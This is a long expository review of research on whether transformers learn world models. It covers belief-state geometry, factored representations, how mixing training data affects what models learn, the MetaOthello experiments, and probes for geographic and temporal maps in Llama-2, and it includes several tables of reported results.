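Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call Sutskever's intuition natural but not formal, and set out to make it precise in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They use hidden Markov models, simple machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who knows this rule but not the machine's current place in the cycle can only assign a probability to each place. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

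| Digits seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The observer revises the belief state η after each token *x* by the rule

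η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine emits *x* while moving from one particular state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add to one. This is the calculation from the doctor and novelist example, repeated at every token and adjusted because the hidden state can change.

The table also shows why a network trained only to predict the next token might keep track of more than it needs for that prediction. The observer gives the next digit even odds both before seeing any digits and after seeing "0, 1", but after "0, 1" it also knows that the digit after next will be 0. A predictor that discarded this difference would predict the next digit just as well but the following one less well. A theorem shows that for a recurrent network, whose only memory is its current state, to predict as well as possible, that state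 must contain everything about the past that bears on the future. The theorem doesn't directly apply to transformers, because they can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues treated the extension to transformers as a hypothesis to test.

Their main test used a machine with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the machine is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners, and each new token moves the point. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Nothing about a transformer would lead anyone to expect this shape, so the hypothesis would have been unusually easy to refute. The researchers trained a small transformer on the machine's output and fitted a linear map from its 64-number activations to the ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced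 the fractal. It emerged gradually over training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the map on a fifth of the inputs and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In that machine, the next-token probabilities have much the same geometry as the beliefs, so the network might have represented only the probabilities. The researchers could distinguish the two with a second machine, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has five hidden states, but an observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched distances between the beliefs well (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between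 next-token predictions poorly (0.31). This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

In Othello, a complete list of moves determines the position, so the ideal observer's belief state is the board. This theory would therefore predict Othello-GPT's internal board. But the 2024 study did not include interventions, so it showed that the belief states were present, not that the network used them.

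### Many hidden facts at once

A real text depends on the writer's profession, mood, nationality and purpose at once, and each added variable multiplies the number of combinations. Five hidden variables with three values each have 243 combinations, and keeping a probability for every combination takes 242 numbers, since the last one follows from the rest. Tracking each variable separately takes two numbers per variable, or ten in all.

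Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a network keeps separate hidden processes apart or tracks their combinations. They ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, so that nothing in a token revealed that it had parts. The theory predicts that the network's activations will vary along 10 dimensions if it keeps the processes apart and 135 if it tracks the combinations. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in a small transformer's activations. The network represented the processes in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. Larger networks with 480 dimensions, enough to track all the combinations, also kept the processes apart.

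The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes come to depend on one another, and tracking each process separately loses information. Even so, the networks first learned a representation with about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps, and only slowly used more. Transformers seem to be biased towards splitting the world into parts, even when this makes their predictions somewhat worse. This somewhat weakens the objection that world models need too much capacity, because a model that tracks a new hidden variable need not multiply the number of dimensions it already uses.

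The experiment with five processes is consistent with the claim that domains share representations, but it does not test that claim, because a single stream with five parts is different from five domains that share knowledge. If the claim is right, a network will use one representation of, say, the order of the weekdays for court rulings, recipes and novels. Suppose this representation takes up *s* units of capacity and *k* domains need it. Separate copies would take up *ks* units. One copy with a connection of *a* units to each domain would take up *s* + *ka*, which is much less if the connections are small and there are many domains. Sharing also counteracts dilution, because a representation that serves only domain *i* lowers the total loss by *p*ᵢΔᵢ, while a shared one lowers it by the sum of *p*ᵢΔᵢ over all the domains that use it. On this reasoning, a model should learn the order of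 the weekdays very well, but the rule for flipping discs in Othello gets hardly any help from the rest of the corpus.

Much writing is also about people who react to one another. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the combined output of simple artificial agents, each of which responded to what another had just done. The networks represented the agents' hidden states in separate subspaces. In a two-agent system, the researchers replaced the represented belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and the ideal predictions for the new belief, although some other systems were harder to steer. When the researchers linked up to five agents in a circle, the number of dimensions in the representation grew in proportion to the number of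 agents, not exponentially.

When one agent's actions were missing from the record, the ideal observer had to track the agents' states jointly, which raised the number of dimensions it needed from 8 to about 22. The trained networks also used more dimensions, 27 on average compared with 16. Most writing omits much of what the people in it did, so ordinary text may be closer to this harder case. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open whether language models trained on real text track agents separately.

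### Ideal predictors and trained networks

The argument is weakest where it moves from the best possible predictor to an actual network. Training pushes a network towards optimal prediction, but no real network reaches it. If a network's average loss is still ε above the minimum, it could be ignoring any set of hidden facts that would together reduce its loss by less than ε per token. The argument therefore shows that training rewards modelling what produced the text, but a network may never learn to do so.

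Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their theory mainly concerns optimal prediction. For natural language, they expect the full belief state to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A transformer could then represent it only in compressed form, and nobody yet knows what the compression would discard. Andreas says that hidden variables are hard to learn without labels. For decades, researchers tried to make programs infer grammar from unlabelled sentences, and the programs often inferred the wrong structure. In his example of a failure, a post-trained version of GPT-3 wrote about a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then explained that she had always made it for them in childhood.

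The training objective determines the best prediction but not how a network organises the information used to make it, so even perfect prediction would not guarantee a representation that a simple probe can read. One programmer set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the task with the two random bits perfectly, yet it did not represent the belief states linearly. The same can happen in trained networks. Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, found that a transformer trained on walks across a grid computed coordinates that summarised the walk, while recurrent networks of similar size solved the task without them.

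Experiments are therefore needed to show how close real networks come. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model, Gemma-2-2B, write ordinary-looking passages while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a transformer with 110 million weights from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text. An ideal observer with access to Gemma's probabilities could identify the active direction 76% of the time. A linear probe on the new network identified it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and matched the ideal observer's beliefs only moderately (*R*² = 0.49).

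A comparison network was trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. It reached 52% on the same test passages, so most of the success came from recognising traces of each direction in the wording, and only a little from learning the order in which directions tend to occur. The result is encouraging for the argument because each token gave only faint evidence of the hidden variable. But the variable influenced every document, so the experiment does not show what happens when such evidence is rare.

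Researchers have less evidence about general-purpose models processing ordinary text, because nobody knows the true hidden states of the process that produced it. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B on web text for groups of features arranged like a belief state, with a corner for each possibility. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one test of whether the position between the corners predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed. The most promising candidate seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. It was the only one that steering the model also supported, but its steering score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

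The results are much clearer when researchers supply the hidden process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open general-purpose models long strings of the letters F, Q and V from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the represented belief with another usually changed the models' predictions to match the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not.

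These models had to work out an unfamiliar process and then follow its hidden state, which is what the argument says varied text should teach them to do. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predict nearly optimally, but a predictor that looks at only the last three to five letters would typically have been about as accurate as Qwen3.5-9B, the model they studied most closely. The researchers also could not rule out that their edits worked by changing the represented next-token probabilities, which form part of the belief state. The models' predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle, far more evidence than most documents give about their authors.

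## Whether mixing sources stops a model from learning any one of them

The signal-to-noise objection is a claim about training, so researchers can test it by training networks on data mixtures they control. Separate experiments have tested dilution, noise and conflict using different kinds of data, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Biographies diluted in web text

OLMo-2, the model family from the experiments on sentence patterns, got over 95% of its training tokens from web pages and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can learn from a small part of such a mixture. They invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A program turned these facts into sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's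 birthplace is St. Louis, MO", varying the order and wording each time. Because the facts are random, a network can't work them out from anything else in the corpus, so the share it completes correctly shows how much it has stored.

The researchers mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained networks from scratch on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. A network that guessed would get about 0.4% of the facts right.

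| Share of biographies in the training text | 70 million weights, 320,000 biographies | 410 million weights, 1.28 million biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | under 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | under 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | not tested |
| 0.3 | 7.3% | under 1% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% | not tested |
| 0.4 | 40.4% | about 80% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | not tested |

As the share of biographies in the training data rises, accuracy on them stays at the level of guessing and then climbs steeply. The same thing happened when Gu and colleagues held that share fixed and increased the size of the network. The lower the share, the larger the network had to be before accuracy climbed. The jump also appeared in the loss on biographies, so it isn't a side effect of counting only exact answers. Networks with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights showed it too, although in short training runs with far fewer biographies.

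At a mixing ratio of 0.2, the small network stored essentially none of the biographies by Gu and colleagues, although it had enough capacity for all of them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers only on similar biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of information per weight. By that measure, a network with 70 million weights can hold 140 million bits, about nine times the roughly 15 million bits in Gu and colleagues' 320,000 biographies (about 46 bits each).

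At a ratio of 0.2, accuracy was still near zero after the researchers extended the run to 512 billion tokens, by which time each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Above a ratio of 0.4, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training needed, as expected if only the number of appearances mattered. Below 0.4, the required training grew at least exponentially as the ratio fell. This is strong evidence that web text competes with the biographies for capacity, and that a larger corpus with the same proportions would not have helped.

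### When a domain is worth its capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing an ideally trained network to someone packing a knapsack. The network has a limited number of bits and minimizes its total loss by using each bit where it reduces the loss most. For web text, the benefit of an extra bit shrinks as the network grows, because it stores the most useful patterns first. For random facts that are all equally common, the benefit of each bit stays the same. If each fact comes up with probability *q* per token of biography, every stored bit lowers the average loss on the biographies by *q* bits until all the facts are stored, so they all become worth storing at almost the same point.

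Let *r* be the mixing ratio, *M* the network's capacity in bits and *H* the total number of bits in the facts. Let *F*(*M*) be the lowest loss on web text that *M* bits allow, so that −*F*′(*M*) is the benefit of one more bit. The researchers prove that an ideal network stores none of the facts if

*r*/(1 − *r*) · *q* < −*F*′(*M*)

and all of them if

*r*/(1 − *r*) · *q* > −*F*′(*M* − *H*)

The second condition has *M* − *H* because storing all the facts leaves only that much capacity for web text.

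A simplified version of the rule covers domains other than lists of facts. Suppose that a world model of some domain takes up *C* bits of capacity and saves *g* bits of loss per token in that domain. It is worth learning when

*r* · *g* / *C* > *V*(*M*)

where *V*(*M*) is the marginal value of capacity spent on web text, the same quantity as −*F*′(*M*). If the loss on web text falls in proportion to *M*⁻ᵃ, then *V*(*M*) falls in proportion to *M*⁻⁽ᵃ⁺¹⁾, and so does the smallest share at which the domain is worth learning. With *a* = 0.3, ten times the capacity lowers this threshold by a factor of 10¹·³, or about twenty.

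For random facts, the simplified rule agrees with the theorem. Storing all of them takes *H* bits and saves *qH* per token, so *g*/*C* equals *q*. The theorem has *r*/(1 − *r*) instead of *r* because web text makes up only 1 − *r* of the mixture. The difference hardly matters for a domain that makes up 1% of the mixture, but when *r* is 0.3 it raises the left-hand side by 43%. The simplified rule also ignores the capacity that the domain takes from web text, which is harmless as long as *C* is much smaller than *M*.

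The theory implies that removing some biographies should help the model learn the rest, because each remaining one would appear more often in the same share of the corpus. Gu and colleagues tried this with the larger network at a ratio of 0.2, where it had learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they kept 720,000, it got 39.8% of the facts about those people right. When they kept 800,000, accuracy was only 1.2%.

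Shortening the text works for the same reason. The researchers took the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies and added compressed entries that gave only a name, birth date and occupation, keeping the total share of biographical text the same. When the compressed entries amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, a network already trained on general text learned 20 times as many birth dates.

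To test the predicted power law, they varied how often different biographies appeared and recorded the frequency below which networks of each size failed to learn them. This threshold fell with network size *M* as *M* to the power −1.152, fairly close to the −1.283 implied by the loss on web text. Their other runs suggest a slower decline. The network with 70 million weights began to learn when each biography made up roughly one in a million training tokens, and the one with 410 million weights when each made up about one in 3.6 million. Depending on how much learning counts as a start, the threshold fell three- to fivefold, compared with about eightfold under the fitted law. The gap may arise because the larger network had seen each biography fewer times, while the theory assumes that training is complete.

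For a network with seven billion weights, the two measured exponents imply that 320,000 biographies would need to make up 0.1% or 0.2% of the training data instead of 30%. At the slower rate, they would need to make up 1% or 2%. Dilution is therefore a serious obstacle for small networks but a much weaker one for large ones, so a small network's failure to learn a domain is poor evidence about whether a large one will learn it.

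Tests of ordinary base models gave similar results. Gu and colleagues asked models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families about 14,000 questions on facts of varying popularity, measured by views of the matching Wikipedia pages. Larger models reliably answered questions about less popular facts. The minimum popularity needed fell roughly as a power of model size, with a different exponent for each family. Page views only roughly approximate how often a fact occurs in the training text, so these results support the general trend better than any particular exponent.

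### Rules cost less than lists of facts

Random biographies are close to the worst case for this kind of competition. Each additional person increases *C*, the capacity needed to learn the biographies, and, at a fixed mixing ratio, makes every other biography rarer in the training data. A rule takes about the same capacity to learn however many examples follow it, and every example gives evidence for it. A world model of Othello is more like a rule than a list, since the same procedure for flipping discs applies in every game.

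Gu and colleagues also tested two tasks that require a procedure. In one, the network had to calculate the slope of a line through two points. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples, and mixed the result with general web text. Accuracy again jumped at a certain network size and a certain mixing ratio. The network with 70 million weights answered 60% of new questions correctly after seeing less than 5% of the possible pairs of points, so it had learned a method rather than memorized answers.

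In the other task, the network had to find the largest of 30 numbers. The examples made up less than 0.02% of the mathematical text, or about one token in ten thousand of the whole mixture when half of it was mathematics. The network still reached 60% accuracy on this rule from fewer than 3,500 different examples, out of 10⁶⁰ possible lists. By contrast, a network of the same size learned almost no biographies even when they made up a quarter of its training mixture.

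The comparison is biased in favor of rules in some respects. The worked examples write out every intermediate result, including the largest number so far, so the network never has to infer a hidden state as Othello-GPT does. Comparing numbers is also useful elsewhere in mathematical text. Finally, the researchers varied the share of the whole mathematical collection, which changed the amount of other mathematics along with the amount of the task, so it is impossible to tell how large a share the task needs by itself.

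Othello can be roughly compared with the biographies, which save about half a bit per token and take up 15 million bits. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights, so at two bits per weight everything it learned would take up at most 50 million bits. If knowing the board saves one or two bits per move compared with guessing among the empty squares, then *g*/*C* is about the same for Othello as for the biographies, and a network of a given size would need about the same share of each in its training data.

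For a model with 700 billion weights, the exponent of 1.152 would put that share near 0.001%, and the slower rate would put it at several hundredths of a per cent. Othello-GPT's synthetic games would make up 0.012% of a corpus of ten trillion tokens, which lies between the two. But extrapolating across four orders of magnitude is risky, and *C* and *g* are both uncertain. Othello-GPT probably has capacity to spare, as Nanda suspects, so learning the board would take less capacity than the model's size implies. However, simple heuristics already provide part of the improvement in prediction, and only what the board adds to them should count. The theory therefore does not settle whether a very large model would learn the board from text.

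Both the theorem and the simplified rule assume that the domain shares nothing with the rest of the corpus. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) assumes, more realistically, that domains share their most frequent skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, and differ in their rare ones. Every domain provides examples of the shared skills, so a network learns them under almost any mixture, and only the rare skills compete for capacity as the mixture changes. Formulas based on this assumption predicted the losses of networks trained on different mixtures more accurately than earlier formulas did, with fewer adjustable numbers, and the predictions carried over to larger networks.

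This evidence is indirect, because Dai and Zheng fitted average losses per domain and did not examine what the networks had learned. It is consistent with the argument that mixing sources does not dilute a representation that is useful in many domains.

### Text that contains nothing to learn

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of adding other text while holding the number of useful examples fixed. They trained transformers on biographies that each appeared 100 times, then repeated the training with seven tokens of junk for every useful one. The junk consisted of biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, hardly any of whom appeared twice, so a network could gain almost nothing by memorising them. The useful information stored per weight still fell by a factor of 20.

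| Training text | Times each useful biography appeared | Useful information stored, compared with 100 appearances and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies and random junk | 100 | 20 times less |
| Useful biographies and random junk | 300 | 3 times less |
| Useful biographies and random junk | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| Useful biographies and random junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| Random junk, with a tag on useful text | 100 | 2 times less |
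| Random junk, with a tag on useful text | 300 | No loss |
| Useful biographies and highly repetitive junk | 100 | No loss |

The comparison in the table overstates the recovery. Without junk, a network trained on each biography 1,000 times stores about twice as much as one trained on it 100 times. At 1,000 repetitions, junk therefore still cuts storage to well under half of what it is without junk.

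Even so, longer training helped here, whereas 3,000 appearances did nothing for the small network trained on web text. The capacity theory suggests a reason. The random junk has no lasting patterns worth storing, so with enough training the network can use its capacity for the biographies. Web text always contains more patterns than a network of that size has learned. Rich text may therefore be a greater obstacle than junk to learning a rare domain, because it can prevent learning altogether, while junk mostly slows it down.

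The effect also depends on how repetitive the junk is. When the researchers drew it from repeated biographies of just 1,000 people, the network stored as much useful information as it did without junk. It could learn about those few people quickly and then had little more to learn from them.

The tag was a single special token at the start of each useful biography. The network had to learn from training that the token marked text with facts worth memorising. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as "wikipedia.org" at the start of a document could do the same job. Ordinary documents often carry similar cues in their layout, vocabulary or tone, so a natural corpus is probably less harmful than one in which useful text and junk look alike.

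None of this junk contradicts the useful biographies, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can recover the truth from records that contain errors. Other researchers' chess models, trained on imperfect human games, come closer to testing this.

### Two sets of rules in one network

Conflict has the most thorough test. The MetaOthello experiments also examined how a network manages to learn two incompatible versions of Othello. Chawla and colleagues used four games:

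- Classic is ordinary Othello.
- NoMidFlip is the variant described earlier, which differs from Classic only in that a move flips just the two outermost discs of a trapped line.
- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out. A move is legal if its square is next to one of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear from the board instead of changing colour.
- Iago has the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square.

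Each transformer had the same number of layers and the same vector length as Othello-GPT. The researchers trained some on 20 million games of one kind and others on 20 million of each of two kinds, with no label to say which game a list of moves came from. They scored the predictions with

*α* = 1 − *D*(*P*, *Q*) / *D*(*P*, *U*)

Here *P* is the best possible prediction, *Q* is the network's prediction, and *U* gives every move the same probability. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with the second distribution when the first is correct. A perfect network scores 1, and one that predicts *U* scores 0.

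| Games in the mixture | Score on the first game, trained alone and mixed | Score on the second game, trained alone and mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | 0.995 and 0.991 | 0.988 and 0.983 |
| Classic and DelFlank | 0.995 and 0.992 | 0.997 and 0.995 |
| Classic and Iago | 0.995 and 0.992 | 0.994 and 0.991 |
| NoMidFlip and DelFlank | 0.988 and 0.984 | 0.997 and 0.996 |

Every score was above 0.98, and mixing lowered scores by at most about half a per cent. Linear probes could still recover the board in both games. The same list of moves can lead to different boards in Classic and NoMidFlip, so if contradictory sources prevented a network from modelling either one, training on this mixture should have produced that failure.

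The networks represented the boards of the two games in similar ways. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the directions that represent a given disc on a given square had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was only about 0.67. Yet when the researchers edited a network's representation of the board in one game using the probe for the other, its predictions changed almost as reliably as with the game's own probe. The network therefore uses the representation in the same way in both games.

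### The same game in another vocabulary

Iago tests whether a network shares a world model between sources that describe the same thing in different words. The network seems to share one, but with the directions for one source rotated relative to the other's. Before any rotation, the directions for Classic and Iago had a similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. Chawla and colleagues then looked for a single rotation in each layer that would turn one set of directions into the other, and the similarity rose to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom when it only has to match 192 directions, but randomly shuffled directions reached only 0.68.

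They also fitted a single rotation for the activations of all layers together. When they gave the network a list of Classic moves and applied this rotation at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its score on those moves was −2.9, much worse than guessing.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learns an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. They are right about the form of the representation, but this doesn't show that the network saves any capacity. Two separate copies of the same board model could also match after a rotation, and we would expect separate copies to have nearly perpendicular directions. It would help to compare networks trained separately on each game, because if a rotation aligned them equally well, the match wouldn't be evidence of sharing.

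An earlier experiment gives more reason for caution. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) translated Othello games into artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the moves, and trained transformers on several languages at once. They then trained a probe to read the board from games in one language and tested it, without rotation, on games in another. When the model was trained on two languages, the probe classified only about half the squares correctly. With 20 languages, some groups of languages came to share a representation, but it was hard to predict which, and probes worked less well between groups than within them.

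When four of the moves had the same token in both languages, the probe's accuracy rose to 97%, even if the second language split each move into several tokens. Real languages and subjects share many tokens, including names, numerals and borrowed words, so a natural corpus should encourage shared representations more than two artificial languages with no shared tokens.

However, a shared representation did not guarantee that later learning in one language would carry over to the others. Hua and colleagues first trained networks on a narrow set of games in several languages, then continued with a wider range of games in just one. Performance in the other languages did not improve, even where the board representations matched. It did improve when the researchers had trained the network to give its predictions for all languages in one common vocabulary. The argument that domains pool their evidence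 therefore requires them to share both an internal format and the parts of the network that turn it into words.

### How the network chooses the rules

If Classic and NoMidFlip share a representation of the board, the network must still handle positions where the two games' boards differ. The best prediction is again a weighted average, this time over the two games, and it requires both boards, at least on the squares where they differ. Chawla and colleagues found that the network separates its two representations of a square roughly to the extent that the square is likely to differ between the games. In the last layer, this likelihood accounted for 95% of the variation in separation between squares. The same moves always leave the same squares empty in both games, and the network's representations of "empty" were almost identical.

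A few parts of the network identify which game is being played. The small neural network inside the fourth layer compares what the two sets of rules imply and responds strongly on squares where they conflict, but hardly at all elsewhere. One attention head in the fifth layer passes this information on, and that layer's small neural network processes it further. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe could estimate the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy.

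To test this mechanism, the researchers took move sequences that were legal in both games and looked at the next moves that only one game would allow. Classic normally received 48% of the probability on such moves. Pushing the mechanism towards Classic raised that share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip cut the share to 1%. The same kind of push on another attention head in the fifth layer had no effect. Switching the mechanism off lowered the probability on legal moves from 99.9% to 96%, and raised the probability on moves that belong only to the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the damage, because the two games usually allow the same moves.

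Andreas argued that a model can handle incompatible authors if the context shows which one is writing. These interventions support his argument in a case where the researchers know both hidden states exactly. They are a harder test than his artificial encyclopedia, because the network has to compute a changing board under each set of rules and can't rely on recalling what each type of author believes.

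The mixture of Classic and DelFlank turned out differently. DelFlank allows so many moves that a random game soon includes one that is illegal in Classic. Of 20 million DelFlank training games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to be legal in both games after five moves, 19 after ten and at most one after twelve. On move sequences legal in both games, a probe in the fifth layer read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network's early layers already favoured Classic, and its representation of the DelFlank board then deteriorated. Editing the second layer to favour DelFlank raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%.

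This behaviour makes sense for prediction, since a second board would almost never have helped. But it means a network can represent a domain well in typical cases and badly in unusual ones, depending on what its training rewarded. Even if a probe succeeds on ordinary examples from a domain, the model may not track the same state when the context resembles something more common.

These unusual lists of moves were the only rare data in the experiment. The two games in each mixture always had equal shares, and each supplied as many examples as when the researchers trained a network on it alone. Chawla and colleagues also used one architecture, trained each network once and never mixed more than two games. Their results are strong evidence that conflicting rules alone don't prevent a network from learning world models. But they didn't test what happens when one set of rules appears in only a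 thousandth of the text, where the network may learn the rarer game too poorly to have any conflict to resolve.

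## Whether internal maps of places, times and objects are more than word statistics

Unlike a rare board game, geography comes up throughout a mixed corpus. News reports, novels and railway timetables all depend on where places are, so a model that represents locations once can use them in almost any text, and dilution by other text should hardly matter. Geography also supplied the first widely cited evidence of a world model in general-purpose language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in the Llama-2 base models, which were trained on two trillion tokens of text.

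### A map in the activations of Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names, each name with a known location or date. They gave the model each name, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained a linear probe on part of each list to predict the coordinates or date from these activations. They then scored the probe on the remaining names by *R*², the share of the variation that it predicts. A probe that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

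| What the probe predicted | Names | *R*², 7 billion weights | *R*², 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
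| Date of *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones, and did worse on some lists. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every list, with the biggest relative gain on obscure New York landmarks, which fits the finding that larger networks learn rarer facts. Models from the Pythia family, which were trained on only 300 billion tokens, did much worse. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made almost no difference to accuracy, so it apparently retrieves the location whether or not it is asked to.

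Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a probe could score well even if the model represented only which country a place is in. If the model's activations had one direction for each country, the probe could assign each direction the coordinates of that country's centre. This would produce a good world map, but the geometry would come from the probe's training labels.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out one country, then applied them to places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they held the country out, which was still much better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map, but at the wrong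 distance. When they held out New York boroughs instead, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, close to guessing. They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, since it might also have features for larger regions that cross national borders.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran only limited interventions. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a single unit whose activation followed the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set this unit to different values as the model completed a sentence saying that a given work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. They also switched off individual units and listed the passages where prediction suffered most. For one unit, the ten worst-affected passages all described climates, and for another, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. These tests show that some units related to place and time affect the output,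 but not that the model uses a map, because Gurnee and Tegmark did not change a city's position in the model's internal representation and check whether answers about the city changed to match.

### Rough maps from counting words

Long before Llama-2, Louwerse and Zwaan showed in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009) that word counts contain a rough map. They recovered the relative locations of cities using latent semantic analysis, which compresses counts of which words appear in the same passages. The method places words that appear in similar passages close together, and this includes the names of nearby cities, which tend to appear in the same texts. In 2012, Louwerse and Benesh did the same for Middle-earth using *The Lord of the Rings*.

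This gives a co-occurrence baseline, which is what can be recovered just by counting which words appear near each other. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that this work covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, but they did not run the baseline on their own lists. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, a simpler method based on co-occurrence. The largest Llama-2 is about two hundred times larger than the largest model in that study.

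*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did so for two of the lists. Word2Vec and GloVe assign each word one vector, which summarises the words that tend to appear near it and is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz represented longer names by averaging the vectors of their words. A third method, Wikipedia2Vec, can also assign a separate vector to each Wikipedia article, so two towns called Springfield have different vectors. None of these methods processes a sentence. Barenholtz trained the same kind of linear probe on the vectors from all three and compared the results on the 5,984 places and 4,707 people in the test set that had article vectors.

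| Input to the probe | *R*², latitude and longitude | Median error, places | *R*², year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 and 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
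| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Plain word vectors explain about half the variation in both place and time. Eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and southern places have vectors closer to that of "dengue". When each place or person has its own article vector, the baseline matches Pythia on *R*² for places and nearly matches Llama-2 for dates. The comparison favours the article vectors, because Barenholtz specifies which Springfield a name refers to, whereas a language model has to infer it. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places.

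Article vectors match Pythia on places only in *R*², and their median error is about twice Pythia's. *R*² depends mostly on the largest errors, so two methods can score the same even if one places a typical town much more precisely.

High scores are also weaker evidence of internal maps than they seem. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average position of each place's true country would give an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. For year of death, knowing only the century gives a score that rounds to 1.00. Much of the language models' advantage over word vectors comes from choosing the right country or century. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only about 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe.

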